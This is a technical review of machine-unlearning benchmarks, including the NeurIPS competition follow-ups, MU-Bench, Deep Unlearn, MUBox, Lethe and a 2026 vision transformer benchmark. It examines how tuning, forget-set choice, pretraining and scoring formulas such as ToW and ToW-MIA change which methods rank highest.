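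Some of the leading entries still beat the earlier methods, but training on random labels, one of the simplest earlier methods, outperformed several others after light tuning. Oleszko's entry was by far the best with its old hyperparameters. The organisers found no good hyperparameter values for the winning entry in their grid. Achour's weighting did not apply to 62 classes, so the organisers replaced it with an ordinary loss, which may have made the method look worse than it could be.

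The competition's ranking therefore did not hold after even a fairly small change of dataset. Triantafillou and colleagues rightly add that a method which fails after light tuning might succeed after more, so the test measures how easily a method can be reused rather than how well it can eventually perform. The experiment shows that some entries depended on the dataset and its hyperparameters. It does not settle the original objection, because the FEMNIST network was again a ResNet-18 and so the results cannot show whether the entries also depended on the architecture.

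### Reusing the winners in 2025

Two years later, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, reused the top three entries to study whether unlearning can skip training examples that had little influence on the model. Because CASIA-SURF was no longer free, they recreated the setup with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and later added other datasets and networks.

The published hyperparameters were not enough, so Kleiman and colleagues searched again over learning rates and numbers of epochs for each method. They looked for values that kept retain accuracy at its original level and brought forget accuracy close to test accuracy, a different target from the competition score. The table compares the numbers of epochs used in the competition with those they chose. The FashionMNIST model was a pretrained vision transformer.

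| Entry | Competition | CIFAR-10 | 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (fanchuan) | 8 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Second (Kookmin University) | 5 | 6 | 20 | not used |
| Third (Achour) | 4 | 60 | 30 | 1 |

The learning rates changed even more. The best value for the winner's forgetting phase was 0.009 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00009 on CIFAR-100. In the competition, 60 epochs of repair would have taken about twice as long as retraining, so this version of the third entry would have far exceeded the time limit.

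Kleiman and colleagues were not trying to rank the methods, but their results also give some evidence about how the top two entries compare. They trained attacks to distinguish forgotten images from test images, so 50% is chance. On CIFAR-10, an attack based on the model's loss was right 50.9% of the time against the winner and 52.2% against the runner-up, too close to separate them. On CIFAR-100, the same attack was right 58.9% of the time against the winner and 53.7% against the runner-up, and an attack based on the three highest probabilities was right 64.2% and 51.2% of the time. By both measures, the runner-up hid the forget set better on CIFAR-100. These results don't show that either method forgot completely, since a more flexible attack that combined several features was right about 96% of the time against both on CIFAR-10.

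The ranking changed again on a language task. Kleiman and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort Yahoo Answers questions by topic. They found that only one of the three methods, the winning entry, was effective after a new hyperparameter search. That entry had failed on FEMNIST after light tuning, which supports the organisers' warning about reading too much into a failure with a small hyperparameter grid.

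Kleiman and colleagues also computed the official score, but with 20 models of each kind instead of 512. The winning entry scored 0.019 on CIFAR-10. This is several times lower than its competition score, but the two are not directly comparable because the number of models affects the estimates of ε. With 20 models, the largest finite ε is about 2.9, and some threshold is much more likely to separate the two groups perfectly by chance. On CIFAR-100, the final score (0.0107) was higher than the forgetting quality (0.0098). This can happen because the formula does not cap the accuracy ratios at 1, so a method scores higher if its models are more accurate than the retrained ones.

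CASIA-SURF is no longer freely available, which makes it hard to add a new method to the competition's ranking. A researcher without the dataset has to rerun the old entries in a new setting, as *Deep Unlearn* did with several of them, and decide how much to tune each one.

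## MU-Bench, Deep Unlearn and MUBox: published methods on shared models

Entrants in the NeurIPS competition wrote new methods for one network. Three benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 instead run existing methods on shared models. *MU-Bench* (Cheng and Amiri, 2024) covers the widest range of data, *Deep Unlearn* repeats its experiments most often, and *MUBox* (Li and colleagues) includes the most methods.

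| | MU-Bench | Deep Unlearn | MUBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 5 in the main results | 18 | 23, counting full retraining |
| Networks | 20 architectures, 34 sizes | ResNet-18, TinyViT | ResNet-18, MobileViT |
| Data | 9 datasets of images, text, speech and video | 5 image datasets | CIFAR-10, first 50 classes of TinyImageNet |
| Forget set | random 1% to 10% | random 10% | random, part of a class, whole class, lowest or highest loss, poisoned |
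| Repetitions | 5 random seeds | 10 initialisations | none reported |
| Tuning | learning rate, from four values | 300 trials per method | values from each original paper, with exceptions |
| Retrained reference | no | yes | yes |
| Left out | most published methods, because of cost | methods that prescribe training, such as SISA | kernel method, Fisher forgetting and L-CODEC on TinyImageNet |

The benchmarks disagree about several methods, and the tuning row is a likely reason.

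### MU-Bench: shared models without a retrained reference

For each task, MU-Bench, by Cheng and Amiri, gives every method the same examples to delete and the same trained model to delete them from, both of which usually vary between papers. They release the examples and models, so anyone can test a new method on the same film-review classifier or speech recogniser. Their main results cover gradient ascent, random-label training, SalUn, SCRUB and Bad-T. Bad-T trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forget set and the original model on the retain set. No method may take longer than retraining.

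Cheng and Amiri name random-label training and SalUn as the most effective methods overall, but the results vary a lot by task. On film reviews, these two methods brought forget accuracy close to chance with little harm to test accuracy, while SCRUB and Bad-T failed to make the model forget. No method worked on spoken commands, where random-label training and SalUn removed very little, and SCRUB and Bad-T damaged the model.

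These verdicts depend on Cheng and Amiri's unusual decision not to use a model retrained without the deleted examples as the reference. They reject it partly because retraining is expensive and the data may no longer exist, and partly because retrained models often stay accurate on the deleted examples. They treat that accuracy as a privacy failure and count lower accuracy on those examples as better. But a retrained model never saw the deleted examples, so its accuracy on them isn't evidence of a leak, just as the age predictor can be right about a photograph it wasn't trained on.

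The choice matters most on CIFAR-100. Bad-T brought forget accuracy close to chance there but reduced test accuracy to about 40%, while random-label training and SalUn preserved test accuracy but failed to forget by this standard. In *Deep Unlearn*, a ResNet-18 retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-100 still classifies 55% of the forget set correctly. Compared with a retrained model like that, Bad-T's near-chance score is far too low. On video clips of human actions, every method left forget accuracy above 90%. Cheng and Amiri call this a failure, but a retrained model might have scored about the same.

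MU-Bench acknowledges that forget accuracy can fall too far. In a task where the model judges whether a statement about two photographs is true, SalUn scored almost 0% on the forget set. Guessing would give 50%, so anyone who reversed the model's answers could recover the deleted labels. The benchmark's ranking is therefore best read as a measure of how far each method can lower forget accuracy without harming the rest of the model. Someone removing bad labels might want this, but the ranking is of little use for judging which method best imitates retraining.

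### Deep Unlearn: which methods keep their rank

*Deep Unlearn* does use a retrained reference. It tests 18 methods with ResNet-18 on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and UTKFace (photographs of faces, sorted by age), and with TinyViT, a small vision transformer, on the first four. Both networks have about 11 million weights. The first of its two main measures, retention deviation, adds up relative gaps in accuracy:

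$$\left|\frac{RA_U}{RA_R}-1\right|+\left|\frac{FA_U}{FA_R}-1\right|+\left|\frac{TA_U}{TA_R}-1\right|,$$

where RA, FA and TA are retain, forget and test accuracy, U stands for the unlearned model and R for the retrained one. The second, indiscernibility, is 1 − |2a − 1|, where a is the accuracy of a membership inference attack. It equals 1 when the attack does no better than a coin toss.

A clustering algorithm sorts the methods into a best, a middle and a worst group for each pair of dataset and network, because many methods score almost the same and a plain ranking would exaggerate small differences. A method fails outright if it does not produce a usable model from each of the ten original models. The final ranking is based on how often each method appears in the best group, and the table gives these counts separately for the two networks. Five of the methods come from the competition,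 where FCS came first, MSG second, CFW third, CT fifth and RNI seventh.

| Method | Retention deviation, ResNet-18 (of 5) | Retention deviation, TinyViT (of 4) | Indiscernibility, ResNet-18 (of 5) | Indiscernibility, TinyViT (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSG | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| CT | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| SalUn | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| CFW | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| FCS | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
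| NegGrad+ | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| SCRUB | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| RNI | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MSG and CT had the most stable rankings. CT is a simple method that transposes the weights of the convolutional layers, which scrambles them, and then trains on the retain set. It was the fastest of the leading methods on ResNet-18, averaging 10.6 times the speed of retraining, compared with 5.3 for MSG. NegGrad+, RNI and CFW all resisted the attack well on ResNet-18 but much less well on TinyViT. Fisher forgetting failed in all nine combinations, and influence unlearning, which estimates the effect of deleting each example on the weights, failed in six.

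Some of this stability comes from the counting rule. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, MSG had a retention deviation of 0.71, not far below the original model's 0.85 before unlearning. Its test accuracy was 38%, against 55% for the retrained model. Its forget accuracy was also 38%, so the attack could not distinguish forgotten images from new ones, and MSG earned a perfect indiscernibility score despite its low accuracy. This result counts as one appearance in the middle group of the overall ranking. CT was also weak on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, with a test accuracy of 81% against 87% for the retrained model.

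Ranking the methods by a different rule also changes which one comes first. *Deep Unlearn* counts how often each method lies on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other method beats it on both accuracy and resistance to the attack. CFW does so four times, CT and fine-tuning three times each, and MSG never. MSG is dependable across these settings, but in each of them some other method did better on both measures.

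The original model and the retrained reference model share the same training hyperparameters, yet on CIFAR-100 the retrained TinyViT classifies 100% of the retain set correctly and the original only 87%. A method can therefore reduce its retention deviation by training longer on the retain set, whether or not it forgets anything. This helps fine-tuning and every method that ends with a fine-tuning phase.

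The comparison between networks is also limited. MSG and CT alter convolutional weights, and they can run on TinyViT because it contains some convolutions. The results don't show how either method would perform on a transformer with few or no convolutions. *Deep Unlearn* applied the strongest privacy test, U-LiRA, only to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, not to TinyViT. U-LiRA is an attack that uses hundreds of models to build a separate test for each image, and both methods resisted it on ResNet-18.

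### MUBox and the kernel method

Li and colleagues include several methods that the other two benchmarks leave out. They give no overall ranking, but report that a method's success depends on the removal request. For example, SSD, which shrinks the weights most important to the forget set, brought forget accuracy to 0% when used to remove every airplane from CIFAR-10. Retraining did the same, and SSD kept test accuracy within half a point of the reference. When used to remove only a fifth of the airplanes, SSD again brought forget accuracy to 0%, but the retrained model scored 93.4%. The tables give a single value for each result and no spread between runs, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

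The CIFAR-10 tables list neural tangent kernel forgetting alongside methods that ran on 50,000 images, but Li and colleagues tested it in a much smaller setting. According to an appendix, they pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, cut it to 40% of its size and used small datasets built the same way as Golatkar and colleagues' datasets.

The published numbers fit this account. When the request covers images from all classes, every attack score for the kernel method and Fisher forgetting is a multiple of 4%, as it would be with 25 forgotten images, whereas the other methods had to forget 1,000. The storage figures also fit. If "40%" refers to the number of filters, as in the SCRUB experiments, the network keeps about 16% of its weights, and the gradient matrix for 500 images in five classes takes about 18 GB. Li and colleagues report 35.91 GB for the kernel method, which is almost exactly twice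 that and far below the 22 TB from the full-size calculation.

Li and colleagues call such departures "minor inconsistencies", which is too mild. The kernel method ran on a different network, with pretraining that most of the others lacked, and on a tiny fraction of the data. Its row is another small-scale result and can't be ranked against the rows above it.

Li and colleagues also ran L-CODEC on the reduced network. For amnesiac unlearning, they trained the original model for 50 epochs instead of 200 to save storage. The tables list both methods under the full-size, fully trained original, so some of the accuracy loss that appears to come from unlearning may have existed beforehand.

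SISA has its own original model, with five shards and a test accuracy of 83.8%. Unlearning with it took 96.5% as long as retraining, because 1,000 random deletions are practically certain to touch all five shards. On TinyImageNet its test accuracy was only 18.4%, which Li and colleagues attribute to each network having about 100 images per class. But the same table lists a retain accuracy of about 7% for SISA. Having few images per class doesn't explain why a model would do worse on its own training images than on new ones, which suggests there was also a fault in the training or the scoring.

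### Inherited and retuned hyperparameters

MUBox and *Deep Unlearn* both test ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with images deleted at random from all classes, but they can report different results for the same method. For five of the methods they share, the table gives the method's accuracy minus that of the retrained reference, in percentage points.

| Method | Test accuracy, MUBox | Test accuracy, Deep Unlearn | Forget accuracy, MUBox | Forget accuracy, Deep Unlearn |
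|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | +0.3 | −2 | +9.9 | −2 |
| FCS | −0.7 | −3 | +9.8 | −1 |
| SalUn | −0.3 | −3 | +8.5 | +3 |
| MSG | −8.7 | −4 | −2.2 | −2 |
| CT | −27.4 | −6 | −21.9 | −5 |

In MUBox, SCRUB and FCS leave the model almost as accurate on the forget set as before unlearning, while CT ruins the model. In *Deep Unlearn*, all five methods come within six points of the reference on both measures. CT ties for first place on indiscernibility there, but someone who read only MUBox would dismiss it.

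Differences in tuning probably explain much of this. MUBox mostly keeps the hyperparameters from each method's original paper, while *Deep Unlearn* runs three searches of 100 trials for every method and criticises comparisons that rely on default values. But the original models also differ in test accuracy, with 93.2% in MUBox and 85% in *Deep Unlearn*, and the forget sets have 1,000 and 4,250 images respectively. Isolating the effect of tuning would require applying both tuning approaches to the same original models and forget set.

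Hyperparameter values inherited from the original papers will probably fail on a new network. First-order unlearning, one of the MUBox methods, changes the weights by a fixed rate τ times a sum of gradients over the forget set. Doubling the number of forgotten images roughly doubles the change if their gradients are alike. Training the original model for longer makes the change smaller, because the gradients shrink as the loss approaches zero. If the gradients are a hundred times smaller than in the original paper, the same τ moves the weights a hundredth as far and the method appears to do nothing. Li and colleagues suspect a similar problem on TinyImageNet, where three gradient-based methods forgot poorly, because the original papers had tested them on less thoroughly trained models.

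The number of passes has a similar problem. An epoch on 50,000 images contains twice as many weight updates as an epoch on 25,000 with the same batch size, so five epochs is a different amount of unlearning on each dataset. In MUBox, SCRUB completely removed a CIFAR-10 class, but when it was applied to MobileViT on TinyImageNet, the model still correctly classified every image in the class it was supposed to forget. Without retuning, it is unclear whether SCRUB is unsuited to MobileViT or stopped too early.

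Li and colleagues did not apply their rule uniformly either. For first-order unlearning, they used a rate of 0.04 in some tests, 0.08 in others and 0.00003 for removing poisoned data. Adjusting the rate is sensible, but they did not adjust most of the other methods in this way between requests.

Cheng and Amiri use the same optimiser and batch size for every method and choose among four learning rates. They describe no search over other settings, such as the number of SCRUB's forget passes or the share of weights that SalUn changes. This favours methods that mainly need the right learning rate over those that need a different balance between forgetting and repair.

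Tuning without a limit is also unfair, because it favors methods with more hyperparameters. If one method has a single hyperparameter with four sensible values and another has five, the second has 1,024 combinations. A budget of 100 trials covers all of the first method's combinations and at most a tenth of the second's. With no limit, the first method's score is the best of four attempts and the second's is the best of 1,024. Even if every combination were equally good and scores differed only by random noise with a standard deviation of one point, the best of four would on average look about 1 point better than it is, and the best of 1,024 about 3.2 points better. Some of the extra combinations may also be real improvements, which is a fair advantage if the eventual user can run the same search.

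*Deep Unlearn*'s equal budget of 300 trials is the fairest of the three rules, but its search uses information that a real user would lack. Three of the four terms it minimises are differences from the retrained model's accuracy, and a company that already had a retrained model would not need to unlearn. The search also uses the same forget set as the final evaluation. The results therefore show how closely each method can approach retraining when the target is known, and they probably overstate how close it would come for someone who had to choose the settings without knowing the target.

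### Why a benchmark's version may differ from the original

Moving a method into a benchmark can change its code as well as its hyperparameters. Li and colleagues examined 49 papers on unlearning for image classification, published in leading venues between 2019 and 2024. They found code for 28 papers and none for 15, and the other six were purely theoretical. Of the 28 papers with code, 12 had full instructions for installing it, running it and adjusting its hyperparameters, 14 had partial instructions, and two had none. Some of the code needed further programming or debugging before it would run.

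The two papers without instructions are those that introduced Fisher forgetting and neural tangent kernel forgetting. Fisher forgetting's nine failures in *Deep Unlearn* may therefore reflect either the method itself or the difficulty of reconstructing it.

Some changes are deliberate. For EU-k, *Deep Unlearn* resets the last layers to new random weights instead of their initial ones, so the method needs no record of the original training. Cheng and Amiri had to redefine random-label training for tasks without labels, so they pair each forgotten input with an output from the retain set. Both adaptations are reasonable, but a poor result for either is weaker evidence against the method as published.

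### Lethe: a shared start with inherited settings

These problems persist in newer benchmarks. *Lethe* (Chen and Shu, 2026) covers federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient data. The model may need to unlearn data when a hospital leaves or a patient withdraws consent. *Lethe* tests twelve unlearning methods on sixteen medical datasets and eight kinds of task, from classifying blood cells to answering questions about scans, with three random seeds. Within each experiment, every method starts from the same trained model and has five epochs to unlearn and five rounds of further training to recover. Method-specific hyperparameters come from the original papers.

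Even on shared models, not every method runs on every task. FedEraser recalculates the model from the updates that hospitals sent during training, so Chen and Shu omit it from tasks where they did not store those updates. They use a pruning method only to remove whole classes.

Chen and Shu conclude that whether a benchmark can separate the methods depends more on the difficulty of the request than on the choice of method. On PathMNIST, the shared model classified only 5.4% of the departing hospital's images correctly before unlearning, and the retrained model 2.3%. Many methods look equally good when there is so little to forget. The methods differed more when the request was to forget a whole class of blood cells. FedQUIT had a retain accuracy of 64.9%, close to the 64.0% of retraining, while FedCARE fell to 27.3%.

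This is a useful warning about easy forget sets, but the evidence doesn't show that the choice of method matters little. A statistical test found no significant differences among the gentler methods, but it could have missed substantial ones. With twelve methods and only four datasets, two methods would have to differ by about eight places in average rank for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

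The inherited settings may also have produced some of the largest differences. BFU, which subtracts the forget set's contribution from a probabilistic model of the weights, had a retain accuracy of 65.5% on BloodMNIST but only 6.1% on OrganAMNIST, where retraining scored 76.4%. NoT did well on CIFAR-10 for Khalil and colleagues but reached only 21.7% on BloodMNIST. It relies on later training to repair the layer whose weights it negates, so five recovery rounds may be too few for it, even if they are ample for a method that barely changes the weights. Tuning BFU's settings and giving NoT more recovery rounds would show whether the methods or the inherited settings were at fault.

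## The 2026 vision transformer benchmark: how pretraining changes scores

*Deep Unlearn* and MUBox each include one small transformer, but both transformers also contain convolutions. A 2026 benchmark covers standard vision transformers, all of which start from pretrained weights. Pretraining helps a retrained model recognise images it never trained on, which leaves less to unlearn. Some models in the benchmark therefore score above 0.9 out of 1 before any unlearning.

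### Why vision transformers start from pretrained weights

A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so it treats neighbouring pixels as related from the start. In a ViT, every patch can exchange information with every other patch in every layer, so the network has to learn from examples which patches belong together. A dataset like CIFAR-10 has too few examples for it to learn this well. Laguna and colleagues' ViT-Tiny, trained from scratch, reached 78% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after they removed a tenth of the data. In the 2026 benchmark, a pretrained ViT-Small reaches 93.7% without its forget set, although it is also about four times as large.

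The benchmark's other main family is Swin. Its patches exchange information only within small windows, which shift from layer to layer, and it merges neighbouring patches in deeper layers. This makes it more like a convolutional network. Most of the experiments use ViT-Small, with 21.6 million weights, and Swin-Tiny, with 27.5 million. The newest version of the benchmark adds DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. The benchmark also includes results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for comparison.

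Each original ViT and Swin model in the benchmark starts from ImageNet weights and is fine-tuned on the whole training set, for 50 epochs on the CIFAR datasets. As in *DISCERN*, the retrained reference starts from the same pretrained weights as the original.

### SalUn

The benchmark compares fine-tuning, NegGrad+ (fine-tuning combined with gradient ascent) and SalUn, or saliency unlearning, which applies random-label training to only some of the weights. To choose them, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, first calculate how strongly the loss on the forget set, ℓ_f, responds to each weight of the original model θ_o. They then build a mask m, which is 1 for weights whose response is at least a threshold γ and 0 for the rest:

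$$m=\mathbb{1}\big(|\nabla \ell_f(\theta_o)|\ge\gamma\big),\qquad \theta_u=\theta_o+m\odot\Delta\theta.$$

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the mask and the change Δθ weight by weight, so the masked-out weights keep their original values. With γ at the median response, half of the weights can change. SalUn chooses Δθ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \text{forget},\,y'\neq y}\big[\ell(\theta_u;x,y')\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \text{retain}}\big[\ell(\theta_u;x,y)\big],$$

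where y′ is a random wrong label and α sets the importance of the retain set.

Fan and colleagues tested unlearning a random 10% of CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The average gap to retraining was 1.15 points for SalUn and 7.15 for random-label training alone. Most of the difference came from the membership inference score. The attack classified 12.9% of the forget set as unseen for the retrained model, 37.4% after random-label training and 14.4% after SalUn.

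### ToW and ToW-MIA

The benchmark's two scores come from Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*. ToW, short for "tug-of-war", multiplies three terms, one for each accuracy:

$$\text{ToW}=(1-|FA_U-FA_R|)\,(1-|RA_U-RA_R|)\,(1-|TA_U-TA_R|).$$

FA, RA and TA are again forget, retain and test accuracy, here as fractions, for the unlearned (U) and retrained (R) models. A model that matches the retrained reference on all three scores 1. ToW-MIA replaces the first term with

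$$1-|m_U-m_R|,$$

where m is the share of the forget set that a membership inference attack, trained on retained and test images, classifies as unseen.

SalUn's results with ViT-Small on CIFAR-10 show how far apart the two scores can be.

| | Retrained | SalUn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 94.1% | 96.0% | 1.9 points |
| Retain accuracy | 99.97% | 100% | 0.03 points |
| Test accuracy | 93.7% | 93.2% | 0.5 points |
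| Forget set classified as unseen | 10.8% | 52.3% | 41.5 points |

ToW is 0.981 × 0.9997 × 0.995, or 0.975, which is nearly perfect. ToW-MIA is 0.585 × 0.9997 × 0.995, or 0.582.

The team describes SalUn as struggling to protect against membership inference, but the attack classifies far more forgotten images as unseen after SalUn than after retraining, which isn't ordinary leakage. The wrong labels have probably made the network unusually unsure about these images, and someone could still use this to identify which images the company deleted. NegGrad+ has the opposite problem with ViT-Small on CIFAR-100, where the attack classifies 19% of the forget set as unseen, compared with 43% for the retrained model. ToW-MIA uses the absolute difference, so a low score can mean either that traces remain or that the method overshot.

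### RUM and the choice of forget set

All the main results come from methods run inside a procedure called RUM (Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm), which divides the forget set by how strongly the network memorised each image. The memorisation score of image i is

$$\Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i]-\Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i].$$

An ordinary photograph of a truck might score 0.02, because the network would recognise it anyway, while one taken from a strange angle might score 0.9.

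Zhao and colleagues found that the best method depends on how strongly the model has memorised the images being removed. They removed 3,000 images at a time from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For the least memorised images, the original model scored 0.988 on ToW with no unlearning, while SalUn scored only 0.774 because it made the network misclassify images that a retrained model would classify correctly. For the most memorised images, the original model scored 0.231 and SalUn 0.886.

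RUM therefore splits the forget set into groups of similarly memorised examples and unlearns them one after another, with a suitable method for each. Groups not yet unlearned count as part of the retain set. Zhao and colleagues achieved a ToW of 0.965 on CIFAR-10 by doing nothing to the least memorised group, using fine-tuning for the middle group and using SalUn for the most memorised. The 2026 benchmark uses a simpler version that applies one method to all three groups, from least to most memorised.

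Calculating memorisation scores requires training many networks. *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (Zhao and Triantafillou, 2024) reports timings that imply almost five days of computation for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The paper also tests proxies that take about a minute. The confidence proxy is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the training epochs, and low confidence suggests high memorisation. The holdout-retraining proxy trains the finished network further on test images and measures how much its predictions for each training image change. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-Small, the rank correlation with memorisation is −0.79 for confidence but only 0.45 for holdout retraining.

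The proxy also determines the forget set, which contains the 1,000 images with the lowest proxy values, 1,000 from the middle and the 1,000 with the highest. Changing the proxy therefore changes which images are unlearned as well as their order.

RUM can change a method's score considerably. With Swin-Tiny on CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ has a ToW of 0.975 inside RUM and 0.851 on its own. RUM also takes longer. Each method runs for 20 epochs in total (5, 5 and 10 on the three groups), compared with 50 for retraining. The RUM versions would probably have been too slow for the NeurIPS competition, which limited methods to roughly 20% of the retraining time.

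### High scores without any unlearning

The table gives results for forget sets chosen by confidence. "Untouched" means the original model before unlearning. The benchmark's results tables omit scores for the untouched ResNets, so the values marked with an asterisk are estimates.

| Data and network | Retrained, forget accuracy | Retrained, test accuracy | ToW, untouched | Highest ToW after unlearning |
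|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Small | 94.1% | 93.7% | 0.940 | 0.975 (SalUn) |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-Tiny | 91.9% | 91.6% | 0.915 | 0.971 (NegGrad+) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50.4% | 84.2% | 0.50* | 0.919 (fine-tuning) |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Small | 69.3% | 69.7% | 0.629 | 0.923 (SalUn) |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-Tiny | 69.8% | 68.9% | 0.665 | 0.867 (NegGrad+) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 64.3% | 74.2% | 0.64* | 0.890 (NegGrad+) |

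Untouched models score high because of how ToW is calculated. An untouched model classifies almost all of its training images correctly, including the forget set. If the retrained model gets 94.1% of the forget set right, the forget term is 1 − (1 − 0.941), or 0.941. The retain and test terms are close to 1 because removing 3,000 images hardly changes accuracy on those sets, so ToW is about 0.94. With the holdout-retraining forget set, the retrained ViT-Small gets 89.2% of the forgotten images right, and the untouched model has a ToW of 0.891.

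A ToW of 0.93 would therefore be a good result for ResNet-18 but a poor one for ViT-Small. Fine-tuning ViT-Small gives a ToW of 0.934, no better than leaving the model alone. Its test accuracy after fine-tuning is only 87.9%, almost six points below the retrained model, which cancels out any benefit from forgetting. SalUn scores 0.582 on ToW-MIA, far worse than the untouched model's 0.895.

Reporting the untouched score makes it possible to calculate how much of the distance to retraining a method covers:

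$$\frac{\text{ToW}_{\text{method}}-\text{ToW}_{\text{untouched}}}{1-\text{ToW}_{\text{untouched}}}.$$

NegGrad+ has a higher ToW with ViT-Small (0.969) than with ResNet-18 (0.880), but it covers less of the distance from the untouched model's score to 1, about 48% compared with about 76%. When the untouched score is close to 1, a small change between runs can move this share a lot, but the raw scores don't separate the methods well in that setting either.

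The same problem affects the benchmark's test of repeated deletion, in which the team divided 3,000 deletions into five requests and used NegGrad+ for each. With ViT-Small on CIFAR-10, ToW stayed between 0.907 and 0.943, but the untouched model already scores 0.891 when all 3,000 images are treated as a single request. The CIFAR-100 result is more informative because ToW fell only from 0.891 to 0.851 over the five requests, well above the untouched model's 0.619.

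### Whether the architectures had the same forget set

The team attributes the transformers' high accuracy on forgotten CIFAR-10 images to pretraining, and their smaller advantage on CIFAR-100 to the harder task. A clean comparison would require the same forget set for every network, but the networks almost certainly had different ones. The team calculated the proxies separately for each architecture. The ResNets' retrained accuracies also match, to the third decimal place, those of Zhao and Triantafillou, whose forget sets came from the ResNets' own proxy values.

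The forget sets also seem to have differed in difficulty. A retrained model should do about as well on a random forget set as on test images, since it has trained on neither. ResNet-18 did 34 points worse on its forget set than on the test set, which would make sense if many of the forgotten images were unusual. In all four transformer rows of the table, the two accuracies are within a point, so those forget sets were about as hard as random ones.

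The retrained ViT-Small's score of about 94% on the forget set is surprisingly high. A network with a test error of 6% would probably misclassify more than 2,000 of CIFAR-10's training images if it had not trained on them. If most of the 1,000 low-confidence images in the forget set were among these, the retrained ViT-Small would score far below 94%. Either confidence is a poor proxy for finding such images with pretrained transformers, or the selection differed from its description. In both cases, the 44-point difference between ViT-Small and ResNet-18 overstates the effect of pretraining. Judging by test accuracy, random forget sets would give a difference of about 10 points.

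Even those 10 points are not due to pretraining alone. The transformers were trained with random crops and flips, while ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. On CIFAR-100, where the transformers' advantage is small, ResNet-50 was trained with augmentation, so this difference may explain part of what the team attributes to the harder dataset. Comparing ViT-Small with a pretrained ResNet-18, using the same augmentation and the same 3,000 images to forget, would isolate the effect of architecture. Repeating the ResNet-18 run from random weights would then show the effect of pretraining.

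Some of the ResNet scores are also doubtful. For NegGrad+ with ResNet-50 and the holdout-retraining forget set, the benchmark gives a ToW of 0.866, while Zhao and Triantafillou give 0.966. Their average accuracies imply about 0.97, which fits the higher figure. The difference matters because the benchmark team concludes that transformers match or overtake ResNets with this proxy, particularly under NegGrad+. ViT-Small (0.931) and Swin-Tiny (0.975) both score well above 0.866, but if the ResNet-50 score is 0.966, ViT-Small is behind and Swin-Tiny is ahead by less than 0.01.

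### ViT-Small and ViT-Tiny rank the methods differently

The first version of the benchmark also compares two sizes of each transformer on CIFAR-10, with holdout retraining as the proxy. ViT-Tiny has 5.5 million weights, about a quarter as many as ViT-Small. The table gives means and 95% confidence intervals.

| | ToW, ViT-Small | ToW, ViT-Tiny | ToW-MIA, ViT-Small | ToW-MIA, ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
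| Untouched | 0.891 ± 0.016 | 0.773 ± 0.020 | 0.831 ± 0.014 | 0.699 ± 0.020 |
| SalUn | 0.956 ± 0.003 | 0.846 ± 0.043 | 0.766 ± 0.039 | 0.640 ± 0.043 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.928 ± 0.013 | 0.862 ± 0.060 | 0.913 ± 0.008 | 0.854 ± 0.060 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.916 ± 0.016 | 0.957 ± 0.011 | 0.968 ± 0.015 | 0.869 ± 0.011 |

The order by ToW is SalUn, fine-tuning, then NegGrad+ on ViT-Small, and the reverse on ViT-Tiny. The order by ToW-MIA is NegGrad+, fine-tuning, then SalUn on both networks.

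The intervals support the change in first place but leave the rest of the reversal uncertain. On ViT-Small, SalUn is clearly first, 0.040 ahead of NegGrad+, but the intervals of fine-tuning and NegGrad+ overlap. On ViT-Tiny, NegGrad+ is clearly first, 0.111 ahead of SalUn, but fine-tuning and SalUn are too close to separate.

All four ViT-Tiny intervals in the table are the same for ToW as for ToW-MIA. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, so at least one of the two columns is probably wrong. The reversal between SalUn and NegGrad+ would still hold if the intervals were moderately wider, because the difference on ViT-Tiny is almost twice the largest ToW interval in the table.

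The team nevertheless concludes that performance trends are stable across model sizes. This fairly describes ToW-MIA, where SalUn is last on both ViTs and both Swins. It also holds loosely for ToW on Swin, where SalUn and NegGrad+ swap first place but their intervals overlap. It doesn't hold for ToW on ViT. The team says SalUn attains high ToW, but on ViT-Tiny its mean is the lowest of the three methods.

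Something other than size itself may be the cause. ViT-Tiny's lower untouched score means it has more to forget, and its forget set probably contains different images. Tuning may also have contributed, since the published unlearning hyperparameters cover ViT-Small and Swin-Tiny but not ViT-Tiny.

The method with the highest score can change with the forget set, even on the same network. With ViT-Small on CIFAR-100, SalUn has the highest ToW on the forget set chosen by confidence, at 0.923 compared with 0.844 for NegGrad+. On the forget set chosen by holdout retraining, NegGrad+ scores 0.931 and SalUn 0.903, although their intervals overlap.

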